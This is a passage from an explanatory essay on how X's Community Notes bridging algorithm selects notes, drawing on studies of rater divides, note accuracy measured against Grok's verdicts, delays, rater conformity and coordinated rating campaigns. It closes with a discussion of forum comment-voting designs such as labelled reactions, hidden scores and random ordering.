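The model gives each person only one viewpoint number, so it can represent only one divide. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people with the same politics may disagree about whether to trust official statistics. If both find a note helpful, they agree despite a real difference in viewpoint, but a model with one axis may not capture that.

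Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X displayed 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Adding the second axis didn't raise the low note terms of the furthest notes, and some of them may have been less helpful. But a single axis loses the information that people at one end of the second divide supported them. The site's designers have to decide whether a note should also have to bridge that divide.

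### What Community Notes selects

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the bridging algorithm against a simpler rule that selected notes with at least 84 per cent "helpful" ratings. In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for the simpler rule. More people also found the bridging algorithm's notes helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

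The researchers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 per cent, although the cut-off for including notes was lower than the one for public display. Both surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive but false note could also do.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, compared the notes on posts with a separate judgement of each post. They collected posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to verify. Grok called 19,042 of them either true or false, in nearly equal numbers.

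| | Posts Grok judged inaccurate | Posts Grok judged accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| X displayed such a note, if one existed | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| X displayed a note, out of all posts | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Inaccurate posts were about 2.5 times as likely to get a critical note, and the critical notes on them were about 1.8 times as likely to be displayed. The writers' choice of posts therefore contributed more to the final gap than the ratings and the algorithm did.

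A displayed note multiplies the odds that a post is inaccurate by 7.0/1.6, or about 4.4. The absence of a note multiplies them by 93.0/98.4, or about 0.95, so it is almost no evidence that a post is accurate. Some of the notes on accurate posts may have been fair, since 37.4 per cent of them dealt with context or details without disputing the main claim.

These figures depend on Grok, which makes mistakes. Another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones in a sample where it could reach a conclusion. Wack and Warren also cite a comparison on 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. Grok's mistakes make the gap look smaller than it is if they are unrelated to the notes, but larger if Grok and the contributors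 rely on the same faulty sources. Grok could rarely have copied a displayed note, because only 55 of the 968 posts that eventually had one already had it when someone first asked Grok about them.

Evidence on whether the notes themselves are accurate is more limited. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares participation across languages, cites emerging research in which notes with "helpful" status tend to be accurate in at least some domains.

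### Missing and late notes

Most misleading posts never get a displayed note. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4 per cent had no note of any kind and 3.3 per cent had a displayed note. X's rules also bar it from displaying notes that defend a post as accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the sampled posts, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than critical notes (60.6 against 50.0 per cent).

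Most notes also stay hidden. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 1.85 million notes in data up to January 2025, 7.9 per cent had "helpful" status and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. Poynter (2024) reported that the "helpful" share was below 6 per cent in the three days before that year's US election. Some hidden notes were no doubt bad, but a good note can stay hidden just because too few people from one side have rated it.

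Waiting for both sides delays notes. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that notes cut reposts by about half if they appear within 12 hours, but by less than 10 per cent after about 48 hours.

### When raters anticipate the result

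Bridging needs raters to give their own opinions. But in September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors on how often their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and new contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes. Someone who wants to write notes therefore has a reason to predict that status instead of giving their own opinion, like the committee members who want their own vote to be correct.

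Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent after the change, and that those who remained had moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This is consistent with raters conforming. But Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and the upheaval could have changed who rated notes and how. The weaker correlation could also mean that raters had become fairer.

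Groups can also try to coordinate their ratings to influence the result. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, although the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused it. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, showed that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between opposing sides, and reported that X has introduced countermeasures.

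### Labels, hidden scores and random order

Other designs leave the counting alone and change what voters can express or see.

| Design | What it adds | What it removes | What stays mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled reactions | A count for each label, such as "funny" | Some liking or agreement from the main score, if there is one | Different reasons for choosing the same label |
| Hidden scores | No new standard | The influence of the displayed total | Every standard the voters already used |
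| Random order | No new standard | The advantage of a better position | Every standard the voters already used |

IPVM, a website about video surveillance, dropped up and down votes because they gave too little information about members' positions. It later brought voting back with four choices: agree, disagree, funny and insightful. A comment with 30 "funny" votes and 2 "insightful" ones is easier to interpret than one with a score of 32. But people may still mark a comment "insightful" because they agree with it.

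*FB/Discord Style Reacts*, a LessWrong post, argues that the most inviting button should affect neither the order of comments nor the author's total score. People could then cheer a comment without promoting it. This works only if cheering satisfies them enough that they don't also upvote.

*LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* proposes hiding both karma and agreement scores for a comment's first hour to reduce herding. Its author also suggested moving the scores below the text. One critic replied that they read perhaps a tenth of what they scroll past and need the scores to choose what to read. The critic also uses scores to rescue comments that an unlucky early downvote might bury, and couldn't do this if the scores were hidden. As a compromise, another user proposed letting people either see the scores or vote, but not both.

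If a site hides scores but still sorts by them, readers can guess that the top comment is popular, and more of them will see it. Someone in the same discussion suggested showing each reader three random comments, without scores, at the top of the page. The critic pointed out that even very popular posts tend to have only five to ten top-level comments, so three random ones would nearly undo the sorting.

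Putting one random comment at the top would disrupt the page less but produce information slowly. Suppose a post has eight comments and 1,000 visitors, and each visitor sees a random comment at the top, so that each comment gets about 125 views there. If 10 per cent of viewers would upvote the best comment and 6 per cent would upvote an average one, the expected totals are 12.5 and 7.5 upvotes, a gap that chance could easily hide or reverse. With 10,000 visitors, the expected totals are 125 and 75, and the better comment is very likely to come out ahead. Random placement therefore works best on busy sites. On a small forum, readers may have moved on to another topic before there are enough votes.
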